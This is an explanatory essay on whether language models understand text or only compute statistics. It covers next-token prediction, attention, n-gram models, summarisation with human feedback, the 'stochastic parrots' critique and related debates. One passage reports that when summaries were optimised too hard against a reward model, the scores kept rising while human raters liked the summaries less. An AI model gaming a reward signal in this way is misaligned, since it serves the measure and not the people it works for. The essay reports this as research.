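# Do language models understand what they summarise and the verse they write, or is it only statistics?

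## What does a language model do when it summarises or writes verse?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT can condense a news article into a few sentences or write a rhyming poem on request, although their developers built them mostly by training them to predict words. Researchers agree on the basic mechanics but disagree about how to interpret this performance. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), some credit the models with humanlike linguistic and cognitive capacities, while others attribute the same performance to memorisation and shallow pattern matching.

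### Tokens and probabilities

A model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common words usually have their own token, and rarer ones break into parts, not always where a linguist would break them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which the software that prepares text for GPT-4 splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Tokens are awkward for verse because they don't record how words sound, and spelling is an unreliable guide. "Grown" and "down" end in the same three letters but don't rhyme. A text-only model can learn about rhyme only from patterns in its training text.

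Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. This is next-token prediction. The chain rule of probability turns the separate predictions into a probability for a whole text:

$$P(t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_n) = P(t_1) \times P(t_2 \mid t_1) \times \cdots \times P(t_n \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{n-1})$$

Here $t_1$ is the first token, and $P(t_2 \mid t_1)$ is the probability of the second token given the first. The rule is exact, so a model with the right probability for every next token would also have the right probability for every poem and every article.

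During training, the model reads real text and at each place assigns some probability $p$ to the token that comes next. The training program then computes a loss, $-\log p$. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. An algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to lower the loss. The process repeats over a large body of text, often trillions of words. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the losses over a passage add up to $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the whole passage. Lowering the average loss therefore raises the probability the model gives to text people wrote.

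To produce text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The program may always pick the most probable token, or it may sample, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, sometimes from only the most probable few. With sampling, the same request can produce two different poems.

### The end of a rhymed line

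Suppose a model has this much of a couplet:

*The kettle sang, the rain came down,*
*and no one stirred in all the …*

The table gives invented probabilities for the next word when the input is both lines, the second line alone, or only the word "the".

| Next word | Both lines | Second line only | "the" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| town | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| house | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.003 |
| street | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.001 |
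| first | about 0 | about 0 | 0.010 |
| all others | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.985 |

If the poem ends in "town", the loss on that word is 0.48 in the first condition, 2.30 in the second and 6.91 in the third. Training on verse therefore favours any change to the weights that makes the model use the end of the first line to predict the end of the second.

The last column comes from a bigram table. An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences, and a bigram model, the simplest useful kind, uses only the previous word. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example from a collection of questions about restaurants in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or 0.33. The model calculates every probability this way. It captures some grammar, such as the fact that a verb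 usually follows "to", but it cannot connect "town" with "down".

Counting longer sequences helps less than one might expect. A trigram model, which looks back two words, produced the phrase "with a smile of associating" from Jane Austen's prose. The phrase doesn't make sense, even though each three-word stretch of it is plausible. A table would need counts of nine-word sequences to include both "down" and the gap in the couplet, and almost no nine-word sequence that a poet might write has occurred before. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the entire web is too small to give good counts for whole sentences. Newer software can look up sequences of any length in trillions of tokens, but it still can't provide a useful count for a sequence that nobody has written.

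Large language models still rely partly on such statistics. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports a search of trained models for the parts that act as a bigram table. The search found small sets of weights, mostly in the first layer, that were both necessary and sufficient for basic next-token predictions. In some cases they made up less than 0.2% of all the weights. The bigram predictor is therefore a small part of these models, and by construction it has no access to the previous line.

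### How earlier words reach the gap

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called a vector. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers (48 in the largest GPT-2), and each layer updates every vector.

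The central operation in a layer is attention. From the vector at each position the model computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it multiplies that position's query with the keys of the earlier positions and its own. This gives one score per position. After some scaling, a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the model adds up the values in those proportions:

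$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The condition $j \le i$ matters, because it blocks information from later positions, and without it the model could copy the very token it has to predict. Each layer runs several such operations side by side, and the products can differ in what they pick out. One may link a verb to its subject. Another may link "it" to "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy", which is Millière and Buckner's example. A second step in the layer then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, softmax turns the vector at the final position into the probabilities for the next token.

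Distance matters little in this scheme. The position of "the" in the second line can draw on "down" in a single step, as easily as on "all". The design makes this connection possible, but experiments are needed to show whether a trained model uses it, and whether the model selects a rhyme before it reaches the end of the line.

After training, the weights stay fixed, and they contain no copy of the training text for the program to search. GPT-2's size shows this. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) reports that GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 GB of text. At four bytes each, the weights take up about 6 GB, far less than the text. Models can still recall some passages word for word.

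### Summarising as prediction

Radford and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 could summarise news articles, although nobody had trained it to. Internet users often write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a short version of a long post, so a model that predicts web text well should give a high probability to summary-like text after that marker. The researchers put "TL;DR:" after each article, let the model generate 100 tokens, sampling each from the two most probable candidates, and kept the first three sentences of the output.

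The results looked like summaries but were not good ones. On ROUGE, a family of scores that measure how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person, GPT-2 averaged 21.4. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and the article's first three sentences scored 31.6. The model mixed up details, such as how many cars a crash involved or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. But its score fell to 15.0 without the marker, so the marker had moved it towards a task for which it had no special training.

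A year later a team at OpenAI, which included three of GPT-2's developers, changed what the training rewarded. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, objected that the usual loss does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. A made-up fact and an unexpected synonym may cost the same. They began with models that had already learned to predict web text, trained them further on Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries, and then did three things:

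1. They showed people pairs of summaries of the same post and asked which was better. The published collection holds 64,832 such comparisons.
2. They trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. For a post $x$ it gives each summary a score $r$, and its loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x, \text{preferred}) - r(x, \text{other}))$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the familiar $-\log p$ again, except that $p$ is now the probability of a human judgment.
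3. They adjusted the summarising model by reinforcement learning, a method that makes outputs more probable when they earn a high reward. The reward came once, for the complete summary, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had started with.

People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with human feedback, to the posters' own in 61% of cases, against 43% for a model ten times larger without the feedback. Part of the gain came from length, since the models trained with feedback wrote longer summaries. With length held constant, people still preferred the summaries of a version with 6.7 billion weights about 65% of the time. The reward model's scores also reflected content to some degree. When the researchers swapped who did what to whom in a summary, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. The reward model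 also had faults, including a bias towards long summaries. When the researchers optimised the summaries too heavily for its scores, the scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less and less.

GPT-2 and this experiment are old now, but their training sequence became standard. Developers first train a model to predict text and then put it through post-training, which covers everything after that phase. Post-training typically includes example answers to imitate and human rankings of the model's own answers. Reinforcement learning, once a small final step, is now a large part of training. The essay *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* puts its share at half of the computing used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, but gives no source for the figure.

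The phrase "trained to predict the next token" therefore describes only the first phase of training. A finished chatbot still outputs one probability distribution after another, but after post-training those probabilities are no longer just estimates of how a human writer would continue. They also reflect which whole answers earned a reward, and those answers can differ from the most likely human continuations. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from their feedback-trained models, the summary to which a purely supervised model gave the higher probability was the one people preferred at most half the time, no better than chance. Post-training still builds on what the model learned from text prediction, and the penalty in the third step was there to keep the model near its starting point.

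### Looking inside a trained model

A model's output alone often doesn't show how the model arrived at a word, so researchers also examine its internal activity, the vectors it computes between input and output. Three terms recur in this research.

A *feature* is a direction or unit in this internal activity that responds to an identifiable property of the text. For example, a feature for a rhyme sound would be active on "down" and "town" but not on "grown".

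A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activity, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it.

In an *intervention*, researchers change a model's internal activity and observe what happens to the output, which tests whether the information in that activity plays a causal role. In one case that Millière and Buckner cite, researchers erased the information about singular and plural, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

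### What a summary and a couplet demand

A summary has to represent accurately a text that someone else has supplied. That text is part of the model's input, and a reader can check every statement in the summary against it. Stiennon and colleagues judged their summaries of posts by how faithfully each one conveyed the post to a reader who could see only the summary. They had people rate accuracy and coverage separately, since a summary can contain nothing false and still leave out the main point.

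Unlike a summary, a couplet has no source to contradict, but its last word must both rhyme and make sense. In the line about the rainy night, "house" would make sense but not rhyme, "gown" would rhyme but be nonsense, and "town" does both. "Town" works only because the words before it happen to allow it, and a writer who doesn't think about the rhyme until the last word may find that nothing fits.

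## What does the charge of "mere statistics" claim?

Language models output probabilities, so calling their work statistical is accurate. The disagreement is over the word "mere", because the critics who use it, or words like it, don't all mean the same thing. The best-known label is "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance), which Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). The paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, using probabilities about how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning".

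That description contains three separate claims, and a fourth is easy to confuse with them:

1. The model recalls its output from the training text, or stitches it together from pieces of that text.
2. The model tracks which words go together but not what they describe.
3. The model's words have no meaning or intention behind them.
4. Everything the model does is calculation, so there is nothing more to explain.

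Each claim needs its own evidence, and people can and do accept one while rejecting another.

### Recall and stitching

Saba (2024), in *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, accepts that models draw superficial inferences from a text but calls these "the byproduct of the memorization of massive amounts of ingested text". In their New York Times essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) also treat a program's learning as memorising. Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to terraform Mars, or alter it so that people could live there. ChatGPT listed considerations on both sides and took no position. The three called this plagiarism and wrote that ChatGPT summarises the standard arguments "by a kind of super-autocomplete". They didn't identify any text that ChatGPT had copied.

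Recall cannot explain every summary, because a model cannot have stored a summary of an article that appeared after its training ended. A defender of the claim could reply that the model might combine stock phrases from news writing with phrases from the article. If a model had only recalled a text, someone with the training data and a good search tool could find the source. For a couplet, finding only the rhyming pair "down" and "town" would show very little, because a great many lines of verse end in those words. Finding the whole line "and no one stirred in all the town" in an old poem would be much stronger evidence of recall.

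The claim that language models stitch together pieces of text depends heavily on how long the pieces are, and Bender and colleagues didn't give a length. If single words count as pieces, every English text is stitched together, whoever wrote it. If the pieces are whole lines or sentences, the claim is substantive, and original lines and sentences are evidence against it.

The psychologist Zhicheng Lin rejects the claim, although he is firmly sceptical that language models understand language and denies that they mean anything by their words. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, argues that training takes models beyond memorisation and lets them handle complex tasks that depend on context. He contrasts them with the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds a conversation by looking up prerecorded replies.

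His position is consistent, because new phrases are easy to generate. Even the trigram model of Jane Austen's prose produced one that Austen is unlikely to have written. So the novelty of a couplet doesn't show that the model understands the couplet's subject at all. Repeating old text doesn't rule out meaning it either, since a person who recites a wedding vow word for word usually means it.

### Words and what they describe

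According to Bender and colleagues, the text a model produces is not based on "any model of the world". Chomsky and colleagues similarly contrast machine learning with the human mind, which they say tries to explain things rather than look for "brute correlations among data points". In their example, anyone who has seen apples fall can predict that another apple will fall. An explanation also covers what would have happened under other conditions. Without gravity, for instance, the apple would not have fallen.

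They also predicted that a program may well misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. By analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something, the program would take it to mean that John refuses to talk to other people. The essay doesn't report testing the sentence on a model. The example does show what tracking words alone would involve, since the misreading comes from a superficial resemblance between sentences.

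A summariser that worked by association would do well on ordinary news and badly on strange news. Suppose an article reports that a patient saved her surgeon's life. In most text the surgeon saves the patient, so a model that tracked only how words are usually arranged would tend to reverse the story. Summarisers should therefore be tested on articles whose facts go against the usual pattern. A couplet is a much weaker test. Verse in the training text links "down" with "town" by sound, and ordinary prose links "town" with people stirring or sleeping. A model with both associations could complete the line without representing a town. Chomsky and colleagues concede that the programs may be useful for suggesting rhymes for light verse, among other things.

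Linguists were arguing about word statistics long before chatbots existed. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) discuss Chomsky's 1957 sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It is nonsense but grammatical, whereas the same words in reverse order are ungrammatical. Chomsky argued that a statistical model would have to treat both as equally remote from English, because neither had ever occurred in English.

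Raw probabilities are a poor guide to grammar. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about $2^{-55}$. The grammatical sentence is about 64 times less probable because its words are rarer. Futrell and Mahowald therefore prefer comparisons in which only one word changes. After "The keys to the cabinet", English requires "are", although the nearest noun is singular. An n-gram model that covers fewer than five words can't connect the verb to "keys". In a matched test, GPT-2 gave the correct verb form a higher probability in all but a few sentences. Futrell and Mahowald also warn that a model can pass such tests through shallow shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

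Futrell and Mahowald's article drew a set of published commentaries, some hostile. In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they describe a mistaken argument that they call the String Statistics Strawman. According to this argument, language has a structure beyond the order of words, and string statistics cannot capture it, so models do not capture it either, because they are statistical and learn from strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald reject the conclusion because a system that learns from strings may come to represent more than strings. They point out that people learn language largely from sound, and nobody infers that people can represent only sounds.

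Some commentators remain sceptical. Futrell and Mahowald quote Bolhuis and colleagues, who call language models "useless for linguistics". They also quote Murphy and colleagues, who say the models capture some statistical regularities but not the basic principles of linguistic structure.

The evidence on verb agreement favours Futrell and Mahowald. But a model could match every verb to its subject without representing anything about keys or cabinets. A more careful form of the association claim could still be true: models learn the structure of language but do not represent the situations that sentences describe. Lin is close to this view. He grants that models capture relations among words and even concepts such as space and time, but denies that they have the knowledge needed to approximate a model of the real world. To test the more careful claim, researchers need probes and interventions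 aimed at the events in a text.

Even a clear success there would not settle whether the model means anything, because a system can represent something without intending to communicate. A weather simulation, for example, represents the atmosphere in great detail but doesn't intend to warn anyone.

### Meaning and intention

Bender and colleagues argue that people who talk to each other share common ground, want to convey something, and form a picture of each other's state of mind. They say that a model's text rests on none of this, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. In their view, readers find the text coherent because they interpret it as they would another person's words. Bender and Alexander Koller had already used a thought experiment about an octopus that overhears messages to argue that a learner cannot get meaning from the form of language alone.

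Lin accepts that models use language but denies that they are language users. His example is the prompt "Mao Zedong was…". A person who types this into a chatbot is asking for a likely continuation, he says, not for the chatbot's opinion. Without later training towards neutral answers, a model trained only on English or only on traditional Chinese text would probably describe Mao more harshly than one trained only on simplified Chinese. Lin concludes that the model has no opinion about Mao at all. The example is weaker than he suggests, because people's opinions of Mao also depend on what they have read and where they grew up. Lin's argument depends mostly on another premise, that a model has had no experience of the world to which its words could refer.

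Lin's main target is research that uses models in place of human participants. The published version of his paper, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, lists six mistakes:

- equating token prediction with human intelligence
- treating a model as the average human
- taking agreement between models and people as an explanation
- anthropomorphising AI systems
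- treating social identities as fixed essences
- substituting model data for evidence from humans

When a model and a journalist produce the same summary of an article, it is a mistake to conclude from the match alone that they arrived at it in the same way.

If nothing lies behind the words, every sentence in a summary can be correct without anyone having asserted it. Bender and colleagues raise the practical question of whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A reader who finds a false statement in a newspaper's summary can hold the newspaper responsible, whether or not software wrote it. If nothing lies behind the couplet either, nobody listened to the rain, and the quiet of the sleeping town exists only for the reader. The quality of the lines isn't evidence for or against understanding.

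No single summary or poem can therefore refute the claim, but an argument could count against it, such as the argument that words keep their public meaning whoever or whatever produces them. Evidence could also bear on parts of the case. Bender and colleagues say that a language model's text does not rest on any model of the reader's state of mind, and researchers can look for one inside the system. Their 2021 premise about training is also dated, because developers now routinely adjust models according to how people judge their answers. This brings readers into the training, though it is still not the same as sharing thoughts with a listener. Bender and colleagues would probably not change their view, since they had already distinguished communicative intent from methods that steer a model towards a style or topic.

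According to a comment under *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Bender and Koller held in 2020 that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Models now do this easily, and the commenter suggests that sceptics have changed their criteria in response. That complaint is fair as far as the predicted limit on performance goes, but it doesn't settle whether a model that outputs "eight" means the number eight.

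Bender still uses the phrase "stochastic parrots". AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"* (2026), a short digest of her interview with IEEE Spectrum, reports that she meant the label only for language models that generate text, not for all AI, and did not intend it as an insult. She still describes these models as systems that produce fluent language without understanding its meaning. Evidence that they rarely copy would not contradict that description.

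### Calculation

It is easier to find people accused of making the last claim than people who state it as their position. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London wrote in "Talking About Large Language Models" that a "bare-bones" model "does not really know anything", because at a fundamental level all it does is predict sequences. Some readers took him to mean that a chatbot is just a next-token predictor and so can't have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, replies that he holds no such view and wishes he had phrased several sentences more carefully. He would now write that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, rather than "reduced to" it.

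Shanahan asks when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". By a bare-bones model he means the next-token predictor alone. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger program, and Shanahan thinks it misleading to attribute beliefs to something entirely passive. A chatbot does behave, but a simple one can't check whether a pot across the room has water in it. For Shanahan, the word "belief" belongs to situations of that kind, where people find something out and then change what they do and say. He thinks the word gradually becomes more fitting as developers add images, then the ability to retrieve web pages or run code, and then a body in a real or simulated world. All these systems still have a language model at their core, so the fact that it calculates can't be what decides for him whether the word fits.

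Taken literally, the claim applies equally to every text a model writes. The model is calculating whether it summarises a car crash correctly or gets the number of cars wrong, and whether it ends the couplet with "town" or "gown". No experiment could count against the claim, because any mechanism researchers discovered would be more calculation. For the same reason, it can't support any of the other three claims. Philosophers use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from such a low-level description that a system lacks some ability. Bender and colleagues did not make this inference about the models' inner workings. They wrote that there are interesting questions about what the models learn of linguistic structure.

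A related argument with more substance is that if neural networks can fit any pattern, their success with language reveals nothing about language. Futrell and Mahowald attribute this argument to several linguists, including Chomsky, and compare it to one about epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to predict the paths of the planets. An astronomer can fit any path with enough epicycles, so a good fit reveals nothing about why planets move as they do. Chomsky and colleagues gave the argument a testable form when they wrote that the programs learn "with equal facility" languages that humans can acquire and languages that they can't.

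Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training models on altered versions of English that break the rules human languages follow. Futrell and Mahowald, co-authors of the study, report that every altered version was harder for the models to learn than English. This contradicts "equal facility" for the languages tested. It does not show that models can learn only human languages, and Futrell and Mahowald don't claim that it does. They add that people may not have that limit either, citing an experiment in which volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and as well as the real one. If some languages are harder for models to learn than others, that difference still needs an explanation.

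### What researchers believed in 2022 and later

In May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed language-processing researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 327 active researchers, 51% agreed. Respondents also guessed what percentage would agree, and their guesses averaged 49%, so researchers knew that their field was divided. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from other material, such as images.

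The even split depended partly on who answered. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the researchers who qualified. In the United States 61% of respondents agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and 58% of men agreed, compared with 37% of women. Americans made up 58% of the sample but 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, so a more representative sample might well have leaned towards "no".

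*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent survey, which asked about intelligence rather than understanding. It received complete answers from 303 researchers in fields from machine learning to neuroscience, and only 29% regarded current language systems as intelligent. The respondents agreed most on generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as the criteria of intelligence, and a person could judge a system by all three without deciding whether it understands a poem. The two surveys' percentages therefore don't show that opinion has shifted since 2022. In their 2026 reply, Futrell and Mahowald write that it has become hard to maintain that the leading models do not understand language at all, but they are two participants in the dispute and not a sample of the field.

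Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. A "no" could therefore come from someone who thought that models only memorise, or from someone who expected flawless summaries but still saw no meaning in them. On another question in the survey, only 36% thought that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language, which suggests that some respondents distinguished performance from understanding. At least some of the researchers who believed that a model could learn to understand from text must have doubted that text alone could measure that understanding.

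## Does "it only predicts the next token" explain what a model can do?

People who argue that a language model can't understand because it only predicts tokens usually leave out a step. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. A language model only predicts the next token.
2. Predicting the next token means calculating which tokens tend to follow which.
3. A system that does nothing except calculate this cannot understand anything.
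4. Therefore a language model cannot understand anything.

The word "only" makes the first premise ambiguous. It could mean that developers trained the model on nothing but prediction, which is true of GPT-2 but false of a chatbot after post-training. It could mean that the model outputs only a set of probabilities for the next token, which is true of both. Or it could mean that the model does nothing between input and output except check which words usually come next. The third premise is plausible only on this last reading, which makes the first premise a claim about the model's inner workings. Neither the training objective nor the form of the output can establish that claim.

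Millière and Buckner, who coined the term "redescription fallacy" for this kind of inference, illustrate it with a piano. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but nobody concludes from this that it can't produce harmony. They allow that the inference can work if someone also shows that such a system lacks the ability in question. In some cases this is easy to show. A pianist can't make a held note swell, because the hammer drops away from the string at once. Likewise, a bigram table can't keep up a rhyme between two lines. Nobody has similarly shown that transformers can't understand, partly because people don't agree on what a mechanism would need in order to understand.

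Rejecting the argument doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. Millière and Buckner recommend starting from the hypothesis that a model works like Block's imaginary machine, which retrieves stored answers, and then looking for evidence against it. Similarly, psychologists who study animals try to rule out reflexes and simple conditioning before they credit an animal with anything cleverer.

### Task, algorithm and hardware

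In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The top level is the task (what the system computes and why). The middle level is the algorithm (how the system represents information and what steps it takes). The bottom level is the physical realisation. One of Marr's examples was a cash register, whose task is addition. It might store numbers in decimal or binary, with a different carrying procedure for each, and an engineer could build either version from wheels or transistors. A shopkeeper who knows that the machine adds can predict every total without knowing how the two lower levels work.

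"Next-token prediction" describes the task, which is what the model should output and how training scores the result. "It's just matrix multiplication" describes the low-level arithmetic, and it applies to every transformer, whatever the model has learned. The dispute about understanding is mostly about the level in between, how the model computes its predictions, which neither phrase describes.

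A small experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) shows that a model's algorithm can change while its task and training data stay the same. They trained a tiny transformer to add numbers as if on a clock face with 113 hours. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on all others. Much later in training, it began to get the unseen sums right too. When the researchers examined the network, they found that it was now converting numbers into rotations around a circle and combining the rotations.

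*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, describes Anthropic's research on how Claude, a commercial model, predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. Claude represents its place in the line as a position on a curve in a six-dimensional space, and it rotates such curves to compare the quantities they represent. This would be hard to guess from the training objective. Counting characters isn't understanding, but the example is evidence against the idea that a model's predictions must come from a table of what usually follows what.

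### The comparison with evolution

Alexander argues mainly by comparison with evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, yet a person working on a maths problem is thinking about maths, not reproduction. By the same reasoning, next-token prediction shaped the model's weights but does not describe what they do.

Alexander concedes that the comparison is slightly off. In his scheme, the AI company corresponds to evolution, since it designs the learning process and wants a profit. Next-token prediction corresponds better to the brain's own learning, which, according to the theory of predictive coding, consists largely of predicting the next sensory input. He relies on this theory when he writes that people are next-token predictors in the same sense that AIs are. Predictive coding is influential, but neuroscientists still argue about how much of the brain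 it explains.

The comparison is also imperfect because a person doing algebra isn't reproducing, whereas a language model doing algebra is still outputting probabilities for the next token at every step. The description "next-token predictor" therefore remains true of the model while it works.

The comparison with evolution doesn't show that language models think. Selection for reproduction produced both mathematicians and tapeworms, so we can't tell whether something thinks just from knowing what it was selected for.

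### Baseball and baking

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) test what "it only predicts the next token" can explain by imagining two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The baseball model can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is hopeless at explaining how to whisk an egg. Both models predict the next token, so that fact can't explain why their abilities differ.

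A defender of the description could fairly reply that the first model predicts the next token *of baseball text*. This explains why the model can answer questions about pitchers, but only by bringing in the training data. It doesn't explain how the model gets from a newly worded question to the right pitcher. For that, Grzankowski and colleagues point to a learned network of associations among tokens, which captures grammar and possibly meaning. They deliberately leave open whether models are sensitive to meaning, and a critic who believes that models only track which words go together could accept nearly all of their explanation.

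They also argue that anyone who calls a model "just" a token predictor could go further and call it just a number cruncher. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that people don't because developers adjusted the numbers so that the model would predict tokens, which gives the system a function. But in post-training, developers adjust the same numbers again so that it will answer questions or give advice, which by the same reasoning gives it a new function. They compare this with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once the manufacturer sold it as one and added colours and moulds. By contrast, many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and seem to have left the formula largely alone, so on this view it is still a water displacer.

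By that standard, GPT-2 was a text predictor that Radford and colleagues used as a summariser, while the model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human preferences really was a summariser. This is a sensible way to talk about what a system is for, but it doesn't show how the system works.

### Does good prediction require understanding?

Some researchers see the training objective as a reason to think that models do understand language. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, accepts the word "autocomplete" but says that to predict the next word really well, "you have to understand what's being said. That's the only way."

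Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known illustration in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA (transcribed in Thompson, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to say the culprit's name, which the model has to predict. Sutskever argues more generally that text is "a projection of the world", so a network that compresses text well enough must learn something about the world that produced it. He claims that the model's understanding deepens as its predictions improve.

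The example is good because the name does depend on the clues. But training might put little pressure on a model to solve the mystery. To use invented figures, suppose there are ten suspects. A model that cannot narrow them down gives each a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30, while one that has solved the case gives the culprit 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. Training does reward the solution, but the loss falls by about 2.2 only once in a novel of perhaps 100,000 tokens, or roughly 0.00002 per token on average. A slight improvement in predicting commas could reduce the average loss by more.

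A model can also name the culprit without inferring anything from the clues. If the novel is famous, reviews and plot summaries in the training text may reveal the name. If it isn't, the model could guess the least suspicious character. That guess might raise the culprit's probability to 0.4 and lower the loss to 0.92, more than halfway to the detective's score. A right answer would be impressive for an unpublished novel in which the conventions of the genre suggest the wrong person.

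Sutskever does have some evidence from inside a network. Before the first GPT, researchers at OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a unit in it that tracked whether the review was favourable. So learning to predict text can lead a network to represent something other than spelling. The researchers learned this by examining the network rather than by deducing it from the training objective.

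The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to Hinton's argument in a blog post, *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*. He says he does a lot of autocomplete himself. When somebody describes a problem in a research meeting, he says what it reminds him of, and this is often useful. Occasionally he has to stop and reason the problem through, which feels different and takes effort. He thinks Hinton overlooks how much of people's competent talk comes from shallow association. Gelman adds that he isn't claiming that AI can't think.

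Introspection is weak evidence about mechanisms, and Gelman has spent decades understanding statistics. One commenter suggests that those years of reasoning inform his free association. The same commenter defends a modest version of Hinton's view, that a chatbot couldn't give sensible answers or use pronouns if it couldn't work out who did what to whom. Another reader raises a more damaging objection, asking how Hinton knows that understanding is the only way to predict well. The reader adds that one could just as well argue that ChatGPT predicts very well and doesn't understand, so understanding isn't necessary. Both arguments assume something that only an investigation of the mechanism could establish.

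Hinton has since described how current models predict the next word. In a 2024 talk reported in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024), he said that old autocomplete suggested "chips" after "fish and" because the phrase is common. Current models, he said, convert words into features that interact to predict the features of the next word, and he calls this process understanding.

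This is a better argument, since it concerns how the model works, but it implies that even very simple systems understand. Hinton presents today's models as descendants of a network he built in 1985, which also learned features for words and used them to predict the last word of a three-word string. It had about 1,000 weights and learned from 100 examples. If interacting features are enough for understanding, that network understood its strings too. Hinton could accept this and say that understanding comes in degrees, but then he needs a way to tell how much a model understands.

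Sutskever has also become more guarded about the models. In a November 2025 interview, which Patel published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is compatible with the detective-novel argument, which is about what a model gains by predicting better, but it suggests that a model can predict internet text extremely well and still have a lot left to learn.

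### What the training objective does explain

The reductive description is most useful when it yields predictions that nobody would make by picturing the model as a small person. McCoy and colleagues derived some in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) ("autoregression" means producing each item in a sequence from the ones before it). They start from three things that shape a model: the training task, the distribution of the training text, and the architecture. From these they predict that a model should do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text and when the task itself is common, even where probability is irrelevant to the answer.

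"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding simple ciphers. The cipher rot-13 replaces each letter with the one thirteen places further along the alphabet, so "town" becomes "gbja". A program that shifts letters decodes every message equally well, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sequence of words and only 13% when it was a low-probability one. The models also handled rot-13, which people on the internet have long used to hide spoilers and punchlines, better than rot-2, which works the same way but rarely appears.

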